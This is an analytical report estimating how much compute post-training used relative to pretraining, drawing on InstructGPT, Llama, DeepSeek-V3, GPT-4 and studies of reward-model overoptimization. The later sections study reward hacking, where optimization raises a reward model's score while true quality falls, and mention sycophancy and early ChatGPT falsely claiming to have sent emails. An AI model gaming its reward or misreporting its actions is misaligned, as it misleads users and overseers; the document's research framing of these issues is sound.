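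The Llama 3.1 base models were also the starting point for *Tülu 3* (2024), a set of models released with their post-training data, code and recipe. Its three stages were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The data is open, so anyone can count the tokens in each stage. Training twice on a million examples of 4,096 tokens each would use about 0.05 percent as many tokens as a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, far below one percent. For a team that starts from someone else's base model, as the Tülu 3 team did, post-training can be nearly all of the team's own training compute and still be a tiny share of the model's total.

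### How direct preference optimization removed generation from training

PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, because the reward model can only score what the current model writes. This is slow as well as compute-intensive. Meta's method of spreading Llama 2 across many processors initially slowed generation about twentyfold. Meta avoided the slowdown by gathering the weights on each machine before generating answers.

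*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a model can learn from comparisons with no separate reward model and no generation during training. The derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF, with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability in the frozen reference copy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best possible model for a given reward is

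π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The usual model of human choice says that the probability of preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that the model can minimize directly:

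−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference copy. Since both answers already exist, the model only has to process them, not generate them.

DPO takes 6N FLOP per token for the update and 2N for the reference copy, or 8N in total, compared with 20N for PPO with full-size helpers. In the invented example of a 10-billion-parameter model with 100,000 pairs of answers, reward model training and PPO took 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP without the pretraining mix. One pass of DPO over the same pairs takes 8 × 10¹⁸, a seventh as much. This reduces this part of post-training from 0.093 to 0.013 percent of pretraining compute.

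*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no hyperparameter tuning, which should also save trial runs. It leaves open how well the trained model performs on unfamiliar prompts, and whether it can overfit to the preferences as PPO can overfit to a reward model. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 because it considered PPO and similar algorithms less stable and harder to scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better. In the Llama 3 recipe, DPO took fewer update steps than supervised fine-tuning.

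DPO still requires pairs of answers, and Meta sampled new ones from the latest model before every round. DPO therefore moved generation from the training run to data preparation, so estimates of "training compute" can easily omit it.

### DeepSeek-V3's hours by stage

DeepSeek's account is the most direct evidence from the end of the period. It lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Pretraining took about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 processors, while post-training would have taken less than two and a half hours using the whole cluster. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 of the $5.576 million total.

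DeepSeek's post-training used 0.19 percent as many processor-hours as pretraining. Because DeepSeek rounded to the nearest thousand hours, the true figure could be between 0.17 and 0.21 percent. Measured in operations, the share may well be lower, since reinforcement learning usually leaves processors less busy than pretraining does. Counting context extension as post-training would change the share more, raising it to 4.7 percent, because context extension took 24 times as long as post-training. DeepSeek lists it separately and describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so 0.19 percent is more comparable with other models' figures.

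The figure is also low partly because DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from a model in the company's DeepSeek-R1 series. The report doesn't list the teacher's training among the stages, and 5,000 hours is probably too few to include it. DeepSeek also excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

Such exclusions can be large. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that developers use 1.2 to 4 times as much compute over a whole project as in the final run, with a median of 2.2. Partly for this reason, a later open project, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure. Post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days, during which the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. Because it is a reasoning model, its post-training share isn't comparable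 with those of the earlier assistants, but this kind of reporting would have made DeepSeek's 5,000 hours easier to interpret.

### Davidson and colleagues' survey of 2023

The sample is larger if it includes more than complete assistants. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator or a web browser. For each technique, they took the size of the fine-tuning run from the original paper and divided it by the size of pretraining. Depending on the paper, they measured both in FLOP, tokens, bytes of text or processor-hours. They separately estimated the extra compute needed to run the improved model. They left out human labor and ran no experiments.

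Toolformer learned to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine in 2,000 training steps, each with 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. At 6N FLOP per token, where N is the model's 6 billion parameters, this training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so post-training used less than 0.1 percent as much compute as pretraining.

| Technique | Estimated training cost, relative to pretraining |
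|---|---|
| Checking each step of a mathematical solution | 0.001% |
| WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser | 0.01% |
| Training on the model's own checked coding puzzles | 0.04% |
| Checking the final answer of a solution | 0.05% |
| Toolformer | 0.1% |
| InstructGPT | 0.31% |
| AlphaCode's selection of programs | 0.45% |
| Orca, trained on a larger model's explanations | 2.5% |
| RETRO, which looks up related text | Under 3.3% |
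| Minerva, trained on scientific and mathematical text | 10% |

Seven of the ten are below one percent, which is why Davidson and colleagues say that post-training typically takes less than one percent of pretraining compute. Using OpenAI's own figure for InstructGPT reduces the count to six. Some of the other estimates are also slightly low because they omit the compute used to generate training data. For example, the model that checks final answers was trained on solutions written by another model, 100 for each of 7,500 problems. Including the compute for writing them, at 2N per token, would raise the estimate from 0.05 percent to about 0.07 percent.

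Minerva's share was large because its fine-tuning was a second, specialized pretraining run. Google trained its PaLM model further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and other mathematical text, using 1,024 processors for 29 days. This took about 710,000 processor-hours, or about 10 percent of the 7.4 million used for PaLM itself. The share of tokens was probably smaller, since at three to four bytes per token, one pass over the new text would be 4 to 5 percent of PaLM's 780 billion tokens. The two shares differ either because the model was trained on some of the text more than once or because the processors ran less efficiently than in pretraining.

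RETRO's developers likewise continued pretraining, on 3 percent of the original data, with a network that had grown by less than a tenth.

Orca's post-training took about 2.5 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model made four passes over 6 million answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At 1,000 tokens per example, that is 24 billion tokens, against one trillion in pretraining. Hiring people to write that many explanations would have been too expensive, but generating them with another company's models was affordable. The 2.5 percent excludes the compute those models used to write the answers.

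Limited data evidently kept most of these shares low. Fine-tuning stayed small when people had to write or judge each example, and grew once developers could use existing text in bulk or have a machine write new text.

### Longer pretraining and heavier post-training

Pretraining datasets grew quickly. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, Llama 2 on two trillion in 2023, and the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion in 2024. Meta saw no sign that Llama 2 had stopped improving after two trillion tokens. It then trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was optimal for training compute alone, because this gave better results from models that need little compute to run.

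Pretraining on more tokens lowers the share even if developers do just as much post-training as before. With the same number of post-training tokens, InstructGPT's recipe would take 0.25 percent of pretraining compute for a model pretrained on two trillion tokens and 0.03 percent for one pretrained on 15.6 trillion. Pretraining compute rose about 120-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, but only the 52-fold growth in tokens affects the share. The rest of the increase came from the larger model size, which also raises the compute needed for each post-training token.

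Post-training grew at the same time. OpenAI had 12,725 example answers for InstructGPT, while Llama 3.1 had more than 200 times as many for coding alone. Meta also repeated the procedure over several rounds and sampled many answers for each one it kept. For Llama 2, it did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller versions on that model's best answers. Generating a token with the large model takes more than three times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model on it. If Meta kept one answer in ten, generating all the answers took more than thirty times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model on the ones it kept.

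Pretraining compute seems to have grown faster than post-training compute until the end of 2024, at least for final runs. DeepSeek-V3's post-training share, measured in GPU-hours, is about a ninth of InstructGPT's, measured in operations. Whether Llama 3.1 fits this pattern depends on whether training its code expert counts as post-training. If it does, the share probably rose.

### What these models leave open about closed ones

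These examples don't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained the assistants they sold in 2023 and 2024. Developers who publish their recipes are not a random sample, and may have had smaller budgets for human data or fewer conversations with users to learn from. Meta rated Llama 3.1 as comparable to GPT-4 on many tasks. If that rating is right, a developer could build an assistant of that quality with post-training that probably used less than one percent of pretraining compute, but that doesn't mean OpenAI did.

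Distillation could make open models an especially poor guide to frontier models. Orca's developers could use answers from another company's stronger models. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so it has to create the same abilities with its own compute or with people's work. Its post-training share could therefore be higher than that of models distilled from its own. But its pretraining sets may also have been larger than outsiders know, which would lower the share.

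## What can be inferred about ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI appears never to have published a compute figure for the post-training of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, or GPT-4, released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* withholds the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency assessment from May 2024, quotes this refusal under a question about training data and lists no newer disclosure. Any estimate therefore relies on OpenAI staff's descriptions of the method, a few loose remarks about compute, and extrapolation from InstructGPT.

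### What OpenAI has said about the method

The fullest account of ChatGPT's training comes from John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its development. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 (Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*) that his team built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which had finished pretraining at the beginning of 2022. They worked on the chat assistant for most of that year, eventually mixed its data with that for OpenAI's instruction-following models, and used reinforcement learning. The survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) also describes ChatGPT as GPT-3.5 plus supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but it is a secondary account and adds little.

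Schulman doubted that an outsider could have matched ChatGPT with one round of fine-tuning on human-written answers. He thought that matching it without reinforcement learning would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. ChatGPT's training therefore probably involved more than a single pass through InstructGPT's stages.

GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022. According to Schulman, the first fine-tuned versions used everything OpenAI had built for its instruction-following models, and were sometimes amazing but too unreliable to release. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, mentions six months of iterative alignment work before the release. It also states, when discussing a truthfulness test, that the RLHF process was the same as for GPT-3.5.

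The launch page describes one addition, a second reward for safety. GPT-4 judged whether answers to safety-related prompts stayed within the rules, and training used this reward together with the one learned from human preferences. If a judge as large as the model in training had processed every answer in InstructGPT's run once, it would have raised the run's compute by only about 3 percent.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT is the right template for both models. It does not show how many answers the models wrote in training, how long those answers were, or whether OpenAI still mixed in pretraining text, a practice that accounted for more than four fifths of InstructGPT's post-training compute.

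### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that the model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining.

The exam scores don't show that post-training was small, because OpenAI was training the model for something other than exams. On the truthfulness test, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. Post-training also made GPT-4's stated confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Because the effects varied so much between tests, the amount of post-training can't be estimated from any one of them.

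OpenAI also wrote on the launch page that "without active effort," RLHF "actually degrades" exam performance. It doesn't explain what the effort was. If it involved mixing in pretraining data, as with InstructGPT, then keeping the average score nearly unchanged might have taken a lot of compute, which would point to a larger post-training share. The exam comparison fits a share of several percent about as well as a smaller one.

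### Remarks about the ratio

The most direct statement from inside OpenAI came from Karpathy (2023), then a researcher there, who explained the training of GPT assistants to developers at Microsoft's Build conference two months after GPT-4's release. According to a transcript of the talk, he said of pretraining, "This is 99% of the training compute time and also flops." The post-training stages took a small number of GPUs and "hours or days", compared with thousands of GPUs and possibly months for pretraining.

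Karpathy put pretraining at 99 percent of both training time and operations, which leaves about one percent for post-training. He was in a position to know OpenAI's real numbers, but he was describing a general recipe. He told the audience that OpenAI had released little about GPT-4's training, and he used GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA to illustrate pretraining. Giving the same figure for time and operations also suggests that he was rounding, because reinforcement learning usually takes more processor time than its operation count would imply.

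His description of the hardware is also too vague to confirm the one percent figure. His slides, *State of GPT* (2023), list 2,048 processors and 21 days for the largest LLaMA model, or about 43,000 GPU-days. One percent of that is 430 GPU-days, or a hundred GPUs for a little over four days. Ten GPUs for two days would be 0.05 percent. Both fit his description reasonably well, although they differ by a factor of twenty.

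The description "a few GPUs for hours or days" fits InstructGPT less well. Its 60 petaflop/s-days would have taken a hundred V100 processors about 16 days at 30 percent of their peak speed. The same recipe would have taken longer on a larger model, so the description probably fits the fine-tuning of smaller models better than the reinforcement learning of GPT-4.

A year later, Patel asked Schulman whether post-training would take a larger fraction of compute in future. Schulman thought it probably would, and called the current split "a pretty lopsided ratio." He was running OpenAI's post-training at the time, so this is reliable evidence that pretraining still dominated in May 2024, but "lopsided" could describe a ratio of ten to one or a thousand to one.

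In September 2025, Epoch AI, an outside research group, gave a hundred-to-one ratio of pretraining to post-training without citing a source. This estimate is more precise but has weaker support. Epoch AI illustrates it with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. A footnote describes the $200 million as a rough guess based on the cost of another company's model, Grok 4, and the $2 million appears to be one percent of that guess.

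Epoch AI's and Karpathy's numbers agree, but without a source for either, they shouldn't count as two separate measurements. Both may be informed summaries of many training runs. They may also both be based on InstructGPT, the one OpenAI model with a disclosed figure, or Epoch AI's may be based on Karpathy's.

### Carrying InstructGPT's run over to larger pretraining sets

A rough calculation can start from InstructGPT, whose whole RLHF run, including the pretraining mix, took 1.65 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining on 300 billion tokens. That is equivalent to pretraining on about 5 billion tokens. The token figure also applies to a model of another size, because the parameter count cancels. The reward and value models wouldn't necessarily have grown in proportion, but they used less than one percent of the run's compute.

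OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens GPT-4 was pretrained on. Assuming ten trillion, a figure between Llama 2's two trillion and Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion, the unchanged InstructGPT recipe would come to 0.05 percent of pretraining. To reach one percent, GPT-4's post-training would need to have been equivalent to 100 billion tokens, twenty times as much as InstructGPT's.

The table varies the size of the pretraining set. The third column excludes the pretraining mix, which leaves about 0.9 billion tokens of reinforcement learning if each prompt and its answer together fill a 2,048-token window.

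| Assumed pretraining tokens | Share with InstructGPT's recipe | Share without the mix | Growth in the full recipe needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion (as for GPT-3) | 1.65% | 0.30% | None |
| 1.4 trillion (as for the largest LLaMA) | 0.35% | 0.06% | 3 times |
| 5 trillion | 0.10% | 0.02% | 10 times |
| 10 trillion | 0.05% | 0.009% | 20 times |
| 20 trillion | 0.025% | 0.005% | 40 times |

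The first two rows are more relevant to ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 finished pretraining about a year before Meta released LLaMA, and OpenAI may well have trained it on much less text than GPT-4. If so, ChatGPT's share could have been between a third of a percent and 1.65 percent without any growth in post-training. For GPT-4, a share of one percent requires substantial growth in post-training under any of the last three assumptions.

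The 0.05 percent is a lower bound only if OpenAI used at least as much compute to post-train GPT-4 as InstructGPT, including the compute for pretraining data mixed in to protect the model's earlier abilities. It probably used more, given the months of iteration. But if OpenAI had found a way to protect those abilities with less compute, it could have trained on several times as many answers and still stayed below 0.05 percent.

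### Whether post-training could have grown twentyfold

Hardware was not an obstacle to using one percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute for post-training. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining took 90 to 100 days. At the same efficiency, one percent would have occupied the whole pretraining cluster for less than a day, and InstructGPT's recipe for a little over an hour. Even at a quarter of that efficiency, one percent would have taken about four days out of six months of alignment work.

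Cost was not an obstacle either. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. One percent of that is $500,000, a small amount for a company about to release its flagship product.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a use for so much compute. With the pretraining mix, ordinary assumptions are enough to reach a twentyfold increase. GPT-4 launched with a context window of 8,192 tokens, four times the length of GPT-3's. If OpenAI had filled the longer window in both the reinforcement learning and the pretraining mix, the same number of examples would have used four times as many tokens. Using five times as many answers, about 1.3 million instead of 256,000, would bring the increase to twentyfold. Real answers would rarely fill the window, but text in the pretraining mix could, and most of the compute went to the mix.

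Without the mix, reaching one percent would have been much harder. The model would have had to write about 28 million answers, each 2,048 tokens long including its prompt. The reward model would have scored them, so people wouldn't have had to judge them all. But Ouyang and colleagues had found, with a small model, no benefit from going beyond 256,000 answers, and OpenAI would have needed a reason to expect a different result with about a hundred times as many.

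Open models from the following years indicate how fast post-training was growing elsewhere. Llama 2's post-training was equivalent to at most 10 billion pretraining tokens, twice InstructGPT's, plus an unknown amount of rejection sampling. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, at 0.19 percent of its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, was equivalent to about 28 billion, nearly six times InstructGPT's. This is probably an overestimate, because it treats GPU-hours as if they were operations.

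A sixfold increase would give GPT-4 a share of 0.3 percent. OpenAI had more users, more money for human data and no stronger model to distill from, so its increase may have been larger. But DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so post-training recipes had much longer to develop. A twentyfold increase by March 2023 is possible, but nothing OpenAI has published implies it.

### Later versions of GPT-4

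The name "GPT-4" refers to more than one model. OpenAI offered developers the launch version as gpt-4-0314, which it promised to support for three months, and announced that the main version would update automatically. In May 2024, Patel said the current GPT-4 was about 100 Elo points above the original. These ratings are calculated from people's choices between models' answers, and under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point gap means people would prefer the newer version in about 64 percent of direct comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training.

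It isn't entirely clear which models they were comparing. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, a commentary on the interview, connects the hundred points with pre-release tests of GPT-4o. A reader replied that Schulman probably meant GPT-4 Turbo. The reader took GPT-4 Turbo to be the original pretrained model with more post-training, and thought GPT-4o was probably pretrained from scratch. This affects the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, because a newly pretrained model has its own pretraining compute, and post-training done on its predecessor no longer counts.

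If OpenAI kept the same pretrained model and continued from the previous version each time, four rounds of post-training at 0.3 percent each would add up to 1.2 percent. If it went back to the pretrained model for each release and trained on all the data collected so far, only the last run would count as post-training of that release, and the earlier runs would count as development. Schulman describes repeated cycles of deployment and data collection but doesn't say where each training run started.

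We can't infer from the gain in ratings how much compute OpenAI used to achieve it. Schulman credits better data, more data, new kinds of annotation and more iterations, and says that together they amount to a good "effective compute increase". This means that the model improved as if OpenAI had used more compute, whether or not it did. He says that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Around 30 examples in the training data were enough to stop this, and the model also stopped claiming other abilities it lacked. At 500 tokens each, those examples total 15,000 tokens, which would take a negligible amount of compute to train on.

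### The order of magnitude

GPT-4's post-training at launch most plausibly used a few tenths of a percent of its pretraining compute. InstructGPT's recipe gives about 0.05 percent, and scaling that up by growth like that of the open models gives around 0.3 percent. Karpathy's one percent would then be a round figure near the top of the range. Later versions could have reached or passed one percent if post-training accumulated from version to version. ChatGPT may have been closer to one percent from the start, because GPT-3.5 was probably pretrained on less data.

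These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, since the amounts of pretraining text and post-training are both guesses. A ten percent share for the launch model is much less likely. It would require about 200 times as much post-training as InstructGPT had, and Karpathy would have had to understate the post-training share tenfold while working at OpenAI.

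## Experiments on why more preference training stopped helping

The reward model's limits are a better explanation for why developers kept RLHF short than hardware or the cost of computing. Developers train the reward model on a limited number of human comparisons, so its predictions are fairly reliable for answers that resemble the ones people compared and less reliable for unfamiliar ones. At first, reinforcement learning raises the reward model's scores mostly by improving the answers. As training continues, more of the increase comes from the reward model's errors, and eventually the answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

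According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, but true quality improves only at first and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that too much RLHF can make a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when measurements show no exploitation of the reward model.

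*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes a small example of overoptimization. A language model wrote many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a very small reward model picked the best one. It picked "A sponge" from ten answers but a description of a tornado from a hundred, scoring the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. A much larger reward model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked a pothole, which the large one scored slightly above the sponge. Because single questions give such erratic results, the paper's measurements average over many questions.

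### A large reward model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization with people would take a very large number of comparisons, because the effects are small and have to be measured at many points in training. Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

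Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They did this with PPO, and separately with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without further training.

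They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where the logarithm is natural and the starting model has a reward of zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

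The formula describes the curves but has no theory behind it. Gao and colleagues chose it by trying several forms, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The matching formula for best-of-n, d(α − βd), passed a stricter test. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Where the true reward peaks

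The peak is where the slope of R is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in plots, so this example uses invented values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward | Relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 56% |
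| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 81% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 6 | 36 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 9 | 80 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The curve has the same shape around its peak for any α and β. At x times the peak distance, the true reward is x(1 − log x) times its maximum. In the experiments without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and therefore to the compute. On these assumptions, a run of half the ideal length gets 85 percent of the possible gain, a run of twice the ideal length gets 61 percent, and a run of about 2.7 times the ideal length ends up no better than where it started. So a developer who doesn't know where the peak is has good reason to stop early.

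The formula also suggests that the useful length of training depends strongly on the reward model. When Gao and colleagues used larger proxies, α hardly changed but β fell smoothly. If β in the example fell by a fifth, to 0.16, the peak would move from d = 4.5 to 8.4, nearly doubling the useful training, and the maximum reward would rise by about half, from 0.90 to 1.34. But β fell only with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each further reduction of the same amount required multiplying the number of parameters again.

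A larger language model did not make longer training worthwhile. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter model did, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A KL penalty didn't help either. The true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend heavily on their settings.

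The experiments covered only two sizes of language model and mostly kept the default PPO settings, so training might keep helping for longer with other settings. The larger weakness is that a model, rather than people, provided the gold-standard judgments. People sometimes choose answers that only look right, which would add to the error measured in these experiments.

### Human judges, repeated data and fresh comparisons

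OpenAI had seen the same decline with human judges two years earlier. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues optimized models against the reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The same thing happened when they optimized for ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text.

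A better reward model needed either more parameters or more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, would therefore have raised accuracy by only a little over three points.

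Training longer on the same comparisons did not substitute for collecting more of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one pass over the data. Gao and colleagues compared repeated passes with new data, measuring validation loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The repeated passes made no difference to the gold score after optimization. Developers couldn't make up for the limited supply of human judgments by training longer, which helps explain why RLHF used little compute.

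New judgments can also help if developers collect them on new answers between rounds of training and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k such rounds, making the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The formula then gives a peak k times as far away and k times as high, which is certainly too optimistic for large k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a later analysis in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimization, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

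Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but quality can still decline as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. According to the 2026 survey, the decline can begin before the model has gone through its preference data once.

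### Where the gains flattened in a larger study

The experiments above used small models and measured reward. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) instead measured how much each way of using more compute improved results on standard tests. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models. The language models had between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. The team also varied the size of the reward model, the number of answers per prompt (from 1 to 16), the number of prompts and the training algorithm.

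The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The model scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning. GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs no value model.

| Algorithm | Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9 billion | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |
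| GRPO | 9 billion | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 32 billion | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of 4 takes about four times as much compute and added 0.1 to 1.1 points. At four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points with PPO and 1.6 with GRPO. If the value model had 9 billion parameters, like the model in training, the larger reward model would have raised PPO's compute per token by only about a quarter. A developer with spare compute should therefore have enlarged the reward model first. However, the published averages have no error margins, and the smallest of these differences may be noise.

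Adding more prompts helped little. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000, and as training went through them the reward rose steadily, but test scores improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Larger language models also benefited less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percent for the smallest to 1.9 percent for the largest. In a smaller study, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10 percent to 20 and then 50 percent. The study suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

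When Hou and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, scores rose much more than when they trained the language model against it. The reward model could evidently pick out better answers than the trained model had learned to write, so part of the shortfall came from the training method and not just from the reward model.

About 60 percent of the study's data was mathematics and code, for which the reward model learned from labels of right and wrong, so the study is also not a pure test of human preferences. The results were worse on AlignBench, a Chinese test that Hou and colleagues used to measure general preferences, than on the reasoning tests. On AlignBench, the smaller reward model did better than the larger one, and using 16 answers per prompt lowered the score significantly. They suggest that the larger reward model overfitted the noise in human judgments.

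### LIMA and the claim that pretraining had done the work

OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, which points to a different explanation for the small amount of post-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

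"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. The examples total about 750,000 tokens, so fifteen passes over them come to 11 million tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in pretraining. That is a post-training share of 0.0008 percent, while InstructGPT's was about two thousand times as high.

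Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT rate its answers on a scale of one to six. Filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point, but using up to sixteen times as many examples did not raise it. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty conversations seem too few to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

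People strictly preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57 percent of the time, so the comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it may sound. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products. For example, it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Such reliability is a large part of what developers want from post-training, and rating single answers to ordinary requests barely measures it.

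*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenged the claim more directly. It found that models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions, did far better on that task than a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. So post-training can do more than adjust an assistant's style, and training on LIMA's examples had left much of the possible improvement unrealized.

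This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only style is left to learn. It conflicts less with the broader idea that post-training draws out existing abilities, because 1,000 worked problems are also very few for learning mathematics. Evidence that models keep gaining ability with more post-training would be a stronger objection to that broader idea, and reasoning models provide some. Hou and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as a case where more reinforcement learning significantly improved reasoning. LIMA's claim therefore describes the assistants of 2023 better than it describes post-training in general.

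### Four explanations compared

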